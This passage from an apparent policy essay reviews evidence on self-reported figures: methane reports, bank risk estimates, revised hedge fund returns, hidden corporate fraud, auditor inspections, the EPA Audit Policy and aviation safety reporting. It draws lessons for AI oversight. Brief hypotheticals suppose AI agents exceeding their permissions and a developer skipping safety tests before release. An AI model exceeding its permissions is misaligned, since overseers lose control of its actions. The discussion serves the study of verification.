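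None of these comparisons shows why the reports were accurate. Norwegian operators may have reported accurately because they measured carefully, because they expected scrutiny, or because well-run platforms leak little and their operators have less to hide. A stronger test would check one company's detailed report in a place where official figures have proved inaccurate.

In *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements*, Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues (2026) have begun such a test in Wyoming's Greater Green River Basin, where MacKay and colleagues found the largest gap between measured emissions and the EPA's inventory. They are comparing the reports of one producer, Jonah Energy, with two sets of aircraft measurements. Jonah commissioned one set, and one of its employees is a co-author of the paper, but the other set came from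 the same independent sensor that MacKay and colleagues used.

These comparisons are possible only when companies report their own figures. In September 2025, the EPA proposed suspending greenhouse gas reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. Aircraft and satellites could still measure the industry's methane emissions, but researchers would have fewer company figures to compare with those measurements.

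## Financial reports compared with audits, revisions and exposed fraud

A frontier developer rates the danger of its own model, and its safety framework ties the required safeguards to that rating. Similarly, international banking rules let a large bank estimate its own risk if its regulator approves, and the estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must have. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. It is expensive to raise, so a bank saves money by reporting less risk. Unlike most AI risk ratings, banks' estimates can be compared with what happened afterwards.

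### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

For trading in shares, bonds and currencies, the estimate is called value-at-risk, or VaR. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. In simplified form, the rules turn this figure into a capital requirement as follows:

required capital = k × √10 × VaR

The √10 converts a one-day risk into a ten-day risk, and k is normally 3. A bank with a VaR of $100 million therefore needs about $949 million of capital. If it reported $80 million instead, it would need $190 million less.

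Regulators test the reports by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its reported VaR. Up to four exceptions in a year have no consequences. From the fifth, k rises and the regulator examines the bank's model more closely. At ten, k reaches its maximum of 4.

This test is fairly good at finding false reports. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 80% of its true VaR should have about eight exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, instead of two or three. It has only about an 11% chance of staying at four or fewer. But the penalty is mild. At eight exceptions k is 3.75, and 3.75 × $80 million equals 3 × $100 million, so the bank's capital requirement only rises to what an honest report would have given it from the start. The bank also faces closer scrutiny, but it has held less capital in the meantime.

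*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that reported its risk accurately would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. These banks came close to that over the whole period, with an average of 0.54, but they averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. In the calmer years, banks seem to have overstated their risk, perhaps to avoid scrutiny.

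A crisis can cause exceptions even at honest banks, so the researchers looked at which banks had them. When a bank's equity, its shareholders' stake relative to its assets, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. Greater risk-taking by weak banks can't explain the result either, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. Under simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that the weaker banks understated VaR by about 20%.

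Still, the banks that lost the most capital may also have had the most outdated models. To test this, the researchers used the penalty threshold of five exceptions a year. A bank with two or three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay below the threshold if it reports carefully. A bank with four or more will probably cross it anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. In the next quarter, banks with two or three past exceptions averaged 0.50 new ones, while banks with four to seven averaged 2.48.

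A bank with more past exceptions may have a worse model, but model quality is unlikely to change sharply between three exceptions and four. Low capital was also associated with more new exceptions above the threshold than below it, which fits deliberate understatement better than honest error. But the study has only 24 observations just above the threshold.

The reports were least reliable in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed to know which banks were in danger. The link between low capital and exceptions was strongest in that quarter, when a fall in equity of one standard deviation was associated with more than four extra exceptions.

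### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans take longer to go wrong than trades, but several banks often lend to the same company. Each bank estimates the probability that the company will default within a year, and these estimates should be similar.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this fact to study German banks after new rules took effect in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted a system in which the bank's own estimate of default risk sets the capital it must hold for each loan. These banks moved their loans in stages because the regulator had to approve each risk model first. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans for which its estimates affected its capital and others for which they did not.

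For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital. At a typical level of risk, this reduced required capital by 12.5–17.5%. The table compares the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate sets the bank's capital | Estimate has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
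| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests they knew how risky those loans were. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if the rules had used actual default rates.

The right-hand column is evidence that the banks could estimate risk reasonably well. Where nothing depended on their estimates, the estimates closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years.

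Banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered existing estimates, since the estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when the new system began to apply to them. The estimates were furthest below actual defaults for loans that banks issued after the reform. The researchers describe this as a change in how well the models worked once banks had a reason to prefer low estimates, and they say their paper is not about outright fraud. An inspector searching for altered figures might have found nothing, and the regulator had approved the models.

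*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks in the United States with less capital reported lower risk than other banks that shared the same loan. The working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's risk estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above. Estimates from banks with low and high capital differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third.

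This comparison shows that the banks disagreed, but not which ones were right. A bank below the median may have judged the borrower correctly while the others were too cautious. However, the low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. If those banks were merely more optimistic, their estimates should have been consistently lower but just as closely related to those rates.

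Both studies found less bias where outsiders had a way to check. In the American data, capital affected the estimates less when the borrower was a publicly traded company, about which there is more public information. In Germany, the understatement was smaller for the few borrowers rated by an outside agency, and larger when banks estimated more of the inputs themselves.

### Hedge funds that changed their past returns

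A bank's estimate is a prediction, so it can be wrong even when the bank is honest. Past returns should be easier to report correctly. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and serve wealthy and institutional investors, voluntarily report their returns to commercial databases. Investors use these databases to compare funds, and researchers use them to study the industry.

Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2015), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, compared copies of these databases recorded at different times between 2007 and 2011 and found that funds routinely revised their past returns. For example, a fund's return for March 2005 might be 3% in one copy and 2% in a copy from a year later. Someone with only the later copy couldn't tell that the figure had changed.

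Many of the changes were small. Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* reports that 20% of funds had a revision of half a percentage point and argues that such a change hardly matters to a fund's performance over a year. It adds that managers often warn that their early figures are unaudited, so investors expect some corrections.

Ordinary corrections should be random, but these revisions were not. Many funds have a "high-water mark", a rule that the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund's value passes its previous peak. Revising past returns down lowers that peak and makes the fee easier to earn. Funds with this rule were 13% more likely to revise, according to a passage from the published paper quoted by the accounting blog Contabilidade Financeira (2015). Their average revision was a cut of 0.62 percentage points, while other funds raised past returns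 by an average of 0.40 points.

Funds that had revised their histories also performed worse afterwards than funds that never had. Patton and colleagues take this as a sign that unreliable disclosures should worry investors. It doesn't prove dishonesty, because a badly run fund might both keep poor records and invest poorly. Either way, an investor with old copies of the database had a warning that other investors lacked. Old copies of AI safety frameworks, which developers also revise, could provide a similar warning.

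### How much fraud stays hidden

Saved copies reveal a false figure only if someone later changes it, so the number of exposed frauds is a poor measure of the total. The collapse of one large auditor allowed researchers to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors feared inheriting a fraud like Enron's. Journalists also had reason to examine these companies, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

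Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The misconduct had already begun, so none of the companies could have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny that followed.

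The share of companies exposed equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud is detected. The researchers assume that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. Under those assumptions,

normal chance of detection = share exposed at other companies ÷ share exposed at former Andersen clients

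For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients, the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

The result depends on the type of misconduct:

| Type of misconduct | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor detected | 29% |
| Accounts that the company had to restate | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 47% |
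| Misconduct that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud comes to light (95% confidence interval 24–45%). This estimate combines fraud detected by auditors with restated accounts, because a suspicious new auditor was most likely to find problems of these kinds. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies allegedly committed fraud that shareholder lawsuits later exposed. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud (interval 7–14%). The same calculation suggests that 41% misreported their accounts in some way beyond clerical error.

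These are estimates of alleged fraud. The companies settled the lawsuits before a verdict, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive. The 41% includes misapplied accounting rules, which may be honest mistakes.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If fraud had been 50% more common among them, the chance of detection would be about 50% instead of 33%. The researchers compared the groups on eight measures for 1998–2000, including statistical scores that predict manipulated accounts, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference. An earlier study had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but Texas companies as a whole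 showed no such pattern.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since some frauds at former Andersen clients probably stayed hidden. If so, the true chance of detection is even lower than estimated. But the estimate could instead be too low if nervous new auditors insisted on restating accounts that other auditors would have accepted, because ordinary differences of judgement would then look like hidden misconduct.

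The figures also mean that about 90% of large companies were not committing securities fraud in an average year. A reader who trusted a randomly chosen company's accounts would usually not have been misled by fraud, but it is hard to tell which companies are the exceptions.

### Auditors whom the client pays

Every company in the fraud study had an auditor, so mandatory audits don't prevent all false reports. One reason may be that a listed company chooses and pays its own auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. In American companies, a committee of directors chooses the auditor, which makes the auditor somewhat less dependent on the managers whose figures it checks. But the company still pays the fee, and an auditor who is too strict can lose a client.

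After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to inspect auditors. It examines a selection of each large firm's audits and publishes the share with serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, give these rates for the four largest firms:

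| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In the 2025 results, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, the rates were 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33% and 34%. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

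In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) found eight of 64 audits deficient but notes that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were false. An auditor who skips a check may still sign accurate accounts. Deficiency rates from inspections also don't apply to all audits, because inspectors concentrate on certain clients and risky areas, as the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, explains in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*.

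The sharp fall in 2025 may not be due only to better audits. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the improvement is implausibly large. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14–17%. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

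Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings. Auditors can challenge draft findings in private. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date, so some of the four may have involved disputes. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, and the audits may really have improved. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so outsiders can read the inspectors' conclusions but can't verify them or settle whether findings were removed.

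### What finance has that AI safety lacks

In finance, companies must follow detailed accounting standards and open their records to auditors, and they face heavy liability for false statements to investors. AI safety has no such standards, its penalties for false statements are new and comparatively small, and third-party evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

None of these studies compares companies that have one of these protections with companies that lack it. Former Andersen clients and other companies followed the same accounting standards, faced the same liability and gave their auditors the same access. More misconduct was exposed at former Andersen clients because the people examining them had stronger reasons to look. Access to AI developers' records may therefore achieve little if the evaluator would rather not find problems.

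*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators, and not mainly on auditors, investors or the SEC. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

The bank studies give indirect support for common standards, since estimates were less reliable when banks had more discretion. They also suggest that penalties work only if they increase with each further false report. Banks likely to cross the penalty threshold anyway had little reason to be careful.

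A regulator could apply the banks' exception count to some AI risks. Norvane might predict that its agents will exceed their permissions in no more than one session in 1,000, and an outsider with access to the logs could count the sessions in which they do. The method fails for rare catastrophes. If Norvane put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the true figure were one in 50, there would still be about an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

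## What reduced penalties and audit privilege do to self-disclosure

Regulators who miss most violations can give firms a reason to report their own. They usually offer penalty mitigation, which reduces or waives the penalty for a firm that discloses and corrects its own violation. The EPA has offered this since 1995 under its Audit Policy. It adopted the policy after several companies faced large fines for violations they had found and reported themselves, as Coors did over its brewery emissions. Many states went further and passed laws that keep a firm's audits out of court or bar penalties altogether.

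### The terms of the Audit Policy

A civil fine under US environmental law generally has two parts. The gravity-based part punishes the firm and depends on how serious the violation was. The economic-benefit part takes back what the firm gained, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The Audit Policy discounts only the gravity-based part. EPA waives all of it if the firm meets nine conditions. It waives 75% if the firm meets all but systematic discovery, which means finding the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.

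Suppose a chemical plant faces a $200,000 fine, of which $150,000 is gravity-based and $50,000 is economic benefit. If the plant meets all nine conditions, it pays at most $50,000. If a worker noticed the violation by chance, the plant also owes a quarter of the gravity-based part, which brings the total to $87,500. The EPA may waive the economic part, but because it can also collect it, a firm cannot count on breaking a rule, confessing and keeping the profit.

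The firm must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it. The 21 days start when any employee has good reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't extend the deadline by leaving an audit unread. The firm must also disclose the violation before a regulator would probably have found it. It usually has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem, and it must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.

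Some violations don't qualify at all. The EPA excludes repeat violations, breaches of court orders and settlements, and violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. It also excludes any violation that a firm found through monitoring that the law already required.

Firms that meet the conditions also get some protection from criminal charges, because the EPA agrees not to recommend prosecution. The agency doesn't routinely ask firms for their audit reports either. The revised policy (EPA, 2000) lengthened the disclosure period to 21 days and clarified the rules for companies that have several plants or have recently bought one.

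Industry critics considered the offer too weak. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists their complaints: the policy is only guidance, so a firm can't hold the EPA to the discount; it doesn't cover the economic part of the fine; and the EPA's intentions on criminal prosecution were uncertain.

### What firms disclosed

The EPA defended the policy by pointing to how many firms used it. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Participants reported high satisfaction in an agency survey, and some said the programme had helped them reduce risks to health and the environment.

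Pfaff and Sanchirico looked at what the firms had disclosed. In March 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The other 89 involved missing plans for diesel fuel spills.

To find out whether GTE was typical, the researchers examined 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which involved about 3,400 violations. They compared these with more than 18,000 standard EPA enforcement cases, brought either administratively or in court.

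| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | EPA administrative cases | EPA court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Violations of the emergency-planning law | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Violations of the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11% | 21% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

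The emergency-planning law requires firms to tell authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites. Breaking it can endanger a fire crew that doesn't know about a tank of acid, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also used fines to measure severity. Disclosed violations drew lower fines, even among violations of the same law. The researchers could also compare fines within eight of the ten legal provisions that firms most often admitted breaking. The average fine was lower for disclosed violations under six of the eight, and the two exceptions both concerned reporting. They concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

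Three of the 137 cases, including GTE's, dominate these figures, accounting for 1,493 of the violations. But when each case counts only once, reporting violations still make up over 70% of disclosures. About half of the fines in the EPA's own cases are missing from the data, but the researchers say their conclusion would hold even if every missing fine were zero.

The EPA's cases also reflect what its inspectors look for, which may differ from the violations that exist. Of the violations that firms disclosed, 58% were of a provision requiring them to notify authorities about potential chemical risks. This provision hardly appears in the EPA's own cases. Inspectors had apparently not been finding these violations, so the disclosures gave emergency planners useful information they would otherwise have lacked, although this does little to reduce pollution.

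Between 1995 and 2020, over 10,000 organisations disclosed violations at almost 28,000 facilities, and more than half of the violations still fell under the emergency-planning law, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *OIG Recommends Controls to Improve Self-Disclosure Screening Process*. Some firms disclosed more serious violations, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install required air pollution controls, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008).

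### Why firms rarely disclosed serious violations

The structure of the discount may explain much of the pattern. Suppose a share x of a fine F is gravity-based, and the firm thinks the EPA has a chance p of finding the violation. A firm that confesses and gets the full discount pays only the economic part, (1 − x)F. Silence costs pF on average. As Pfaff and Sanchirico show, confession is cheaper when

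x > 1 − p

Raising the fine would not lead more firms to confess, because it would raise the cost of confessing and the expected cost of staying silent in the same proportion. If the chance of detection is 10%, a firm gains by confessing only if more than 90% of the fine is gravity-based.

Paperwork violations easily meet this condition, because a firm saves little by not filing a form. GTE's economic gain was $52,264, and the gravity-based part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing was cheaper for GTE if it thought the chance of detection was more than about 2%. But if a factory saves a lot by not treating its wastewater, and that economic benefit makes up half of its fine, confessing is cheaper only if it thinks it will probably be caught.

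The evidence for this explanation is thin. Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown of the fine for only seven cases besides GTE's. In five of them, the economic part was 2% of the total or less.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that skipped a safety test to release a model before a competitor. Most of its gain would come from the early release. If a regulator waived the punitive part of the fine but still took back this gain, the developer would have little reason to confess unless it was likely to be caught.

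Confessing to pollution can also bring private lawsuits, because many US environmental laws let citizens sue violators. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a reporting failure a firm has corrected and disclosed usually can't support such a suit, whereas people harmed by illegal emissions have a stronger claim. Reporting failures may also be cheaper for a firm to find than illegal emissions.

The policy's eligibility rules also affect self-disclosure. Many large polluters must monitor their emissions by law, and violations they find that way don't qualify for reduced penalties. The exclusion for serious harm seems less important. According to EPA guidance quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, the agency refused a reduction on that ground fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, including one case in which an employee died. But firms with such violations may have known they didn't qualify and never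 applied.

Some firms may also be disclosing minor violations to distract from major ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico warned in their earlier paper. Their conversations with EPA staff did not settle whether this happens. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the agency could test for it by convincing firms in some areas that disclosure would not affect their chance of being inspected. If those firms then disclosed less, they had probably been using disclosures to avoid inspections.

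Other firms may fix serious violations without disclosing them. Nobody knows how many audits firms carry out without disclosing the results, so the small number of serious disclosures doesn't show that audits find few serious problems.

Even minor disclosures could help if they saved inspectors time, but the EPA has to process them. Since 2015 it has used an online portal that automatically handles routine disclosures, mostly those made under the emergency-planning law, and puts the rest in a second category. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), concluded that the agency could not ensure that it was screening disclosures effectively for crimes and imminent hazards. The problem was in the second category, where a serious violation would appear. A firm could therefore report a dangerous problem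 truthfully and on time without anyone at the agency acting on it.

### Which firms disclose

Short and Toffel (2008) found that firms disclose more when inspectors have recently visited, as we would expect if they disclose because they fear detection. An earlier version of their study, *Turning Themselves In*, reports more disclosure among facilities that had recently faced inspections or enforcement actions. Larger facilities and those the EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny also disclosed more. In one initiative aimed at small steel mills, the EPA wrote to the mills and invited them to disclose violations before inspections increased.

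Stretesky (2006), by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. The study compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 companies chosen at random from the thousands that the EPA had caught in the same period. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and companies used the policy more for violations of reporting requirements than for emissions violations.

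Different comparison groups may explain the conflict. Short and Toffel compared facilities that disclosed with facilities that did not, whether or not regulators had caught them. In Stretesky's study, regulators had caught every company in the comparison group, and companies that regulators catch tend to be those they inspect often.

Suppose 2,000 companies have violations, and half of them were recently inspected. Among the inspected companies, 40 disclose and regulators catch another 100. Among the rest, 20 disclose and regulators catch another 50. Inspection has doubled the disclosure rate, from 2% to 4%. But two-thirds of the companies that disclosed had been inspected, and so had two-thirds of those caught. Comparing only these two groups would show no effect of inspection on disclosure.

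An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) also used companies that regulators had caught as its comparison group, but looked at how often regulators inspected a company's whole industry and region. It found more disclosure where inspections were frequent, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007). Companies may respond to the general level of enforcement around them as well as to their own inspections.

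In Short and Toffel's study, inspections and disclosures could have risen together even if inspections had no effect, because the facilities that inspectors already suspected may also have had more to disclose. On balance, the evidence favours a link between enforcement and disclosure, but unlike a study in Norway, none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

### Whether firms behave better after disclosing

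A regulator could also treat disclosure as a sign that a firm can be trusted. To use the Audit Policy in full, a firm needs a working system for finding its own violations, and that system might also prevent accidents. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this by counting "one-time releases", toxic emissions from unusual events such as a ruptured tank.

They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with thousands that had not. The facilities in each matched group belonged to the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The researchers then followed those with suitable data on toxic releases for up to five years. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer one-time releases than expected based on the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7.

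The improvement came mainly from facilities with clean records. One-time releases fell by 23% at facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions and by 7% at those with a recent offence, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.06), so the study is weak evidence that disclosure doesn't predict improvement at facilities with bad records. The abstract of the published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports better environmental performance among disclosing firms without mentioning that the improvement was mainly at facilities with clean records.

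The study also depends on another self-report. Facilities count their own one-time releases for the Toxics Release Inventory, so a facility could appear to improve by underreporting accidents. However, a firm that recently set up a better system for finding violations should, if anything, record its accidents more completely, which would make a real improvement look smaller. Matching also can't rule out a common cause, such as a new manager who might disclose old violations and replace leaking tanks in the same year.

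Regulators seem to have rewarded disclosure by inspecting less, although the EPA had never promised fewer inspections. Inspections under the Clean Air Act fell by 17% after a facility disclosed. They fell by 23% at facilities with clean records, while Toffel and Short found no evidence of a drop at the others. They conclude that regulators were distinguishing good firms from bad ones. Inspectors disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One told the researchers that it would make her less suspicious of a firm, and another said that a firm with one mistake probably had others.

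*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007), a study of hazardous waste rules, found a similar reward but for different firms. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, and those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. If that is right, a firm with much to hide could disclose something small to reduce its chance of inspection. The two studies covered different laws, and Stafford followed facilities for only two years, so each could be correct for its own programme.

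Fewer inspections also make it harder to measure compliance. If inspectors visit a firm less often, they will probably record fewer violations there, even if its compliance hasn't changed. Inspectors might also be more lenient with firms that cooperate, as Toffel and Short acknowledged in their 2007 draft. Counts of accidental releases avoid both problems because they don't come from inspectors.

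Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Explicit threats may therefore produce disclosures but less lasting change than close supervision does. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

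Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied audits at manufacturing plants in Michigan directly, rather than inferring them from disclosures. They found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. Plants with poor records were less likely to audit, so incentives to audit may mostly attract firms that would have complied anyway.

### The policy in 2025 and 2026

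The Audit Policy was still in force in 2026, and its use had barely changed. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in the 2025 fiscal year, covering violations at 957 facilities. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022) reports that the agency had received an average of just over 540 electronic disclosures a year since 2016. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, so the comparison is approximate.

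In a December 2025 EPA memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025) told enforcement staff to encourage voluntary audits so that firms would "find and fix" their own problems. Under the same memo, staff who want a settlement to include a third-party audit or verification need approval from the head of the enforcement office before they raise it with the firm. The agency is therefore asking firms to report more about themselves while limiting one of its ways to verify the reports.

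The theory of self-reporting predicts that firms will ignore an offer of leniency if they don't expect to be caught. Pritzlaff wrote that firm and swift enforcement remained essential, and the EPA reported concluding 2,127 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in nine years. But Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* that former officials credit the previous administration for those results, and that environmental groups have found a historic downturn in enforcement. Concluded cases are a poor guide to the current threat of enforcement because many begin years earlier. The disclosure figures end in September 2025, before the memo, so they can't show its effect.

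### Audit privilege and immunity

Audit privilege keeps a firm's internal audit findings from being used as evidence against it, which makes it safer for the firm to look for problems. Immunity bars penalties for violations that the firm discloses, so reporting them is safer too.

Oregon passed the first state audit privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, five states had only a privilege law, Rhode Island had only an immunity law, and 20 states had both, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico cite. The EPA called such policies "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

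Supporters of audit privilege argue that firms won't investigate themselves if their findings can be used against them in court. Opponents, including Dana (1996), reply that secrecy weakens the incentive to fix what an audit finds. Orts and Murray (1997) proposed a compromise in which a firm would receive privilege only if it carried out audits under an EPA-supervised disclosure system.

The earlier example from Pfaff and Sanchirico's model of self-auditing, in which investigating doubled a firm's expected penalty from $150,000 to $300,000, illustrates both arguments. If privilege keeps the expected penalty at $150,000, the firm has no reason to avoid investigating. But if the repair costs $200,000, the firm won't fix the fault, whereas a firm that had investigated without privilege would fix it to avoid the expected $300,000 penalty.

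Lawmakers can reduce this problem by attaching conditions to the privilege. Under Oregon's statute, a firm loses the privilege if its audit reveals a violation that the firm doesn't promptly try to correct. The condition is hard to enforce, though, because an outsider who can't see the audit may not know there was anything to correct.

Immunity that covers the whole fine lets a firm keep what it gained by breaking the rule, as long as it confesses before anyone finds out. A competitor that obeyed the rule and paid for the equipment needed to comply is then worse off. But statutory immunity binds the state's regulators, whereas the EPA's discount is only guidance.

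*Turning Themselves In* tested the two protections separately and found some evidence that state immunity laws increased disclosure under the federal Audit Policy, but none that audit privilege did. This fits the theory, because immunity reduces the penalties a firm faces if it discloses a violation, while privilege makes it less likely that a firm's own documents will expose a violation it keeps quiet about, and so may even make silence more attractive.

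Privilege may still serve its main purpose despite this result, because it could lead firms to carry out more audits and fix more problems without disclosing any of them, which a study of disclosures would miss. State immunity also doesn't bind the EPA, so it may have had more influence on disclosures to state agencies than on the federal ones in the study. States did not adopt these laws at random, either. A state that passes an immunity law may already have a more cooperative relationship with industry, which could itself encourage firms to come forward.

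Audit privilege could make it harder to tell whether a firm's reports are true, by keeping evidence like the oil companies' own surveys of methane leaks out of court.

### Aviation reports meant for learning

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975 to collect and share such warnings.

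Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent.

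This arrangement makes reporting less risky than the Audit Policy does, because confidentiality also protects against lawsuits and lost customers. People may therefore report even if they have almost no chance of being caught. The FAA also asks for reports from the individuals who saw what happened, and they may have less to lose than their employer.

Aviation safety reports can be confidential because their purpose is to identify hazards. An airline that wants to avoid a confusing approach to an airport needs to know what confused the pilot, but not the pilot's name. The EPA, by contrast, needs to know which plant broke a rule so that it can check that the plant has stopped. The FAA and NASA can also learn a lot even if most incidents go unreported, as long as the important hazards appear in some reports.

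For the same reason, the reports can't show how safe aviation is. If reports of runway mistakes double, pilots may be making twice as many mistakes or may have become more willing to admit them. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. The public also can't use the reports to compare airlines, because NASA removes details that would identify the airline.

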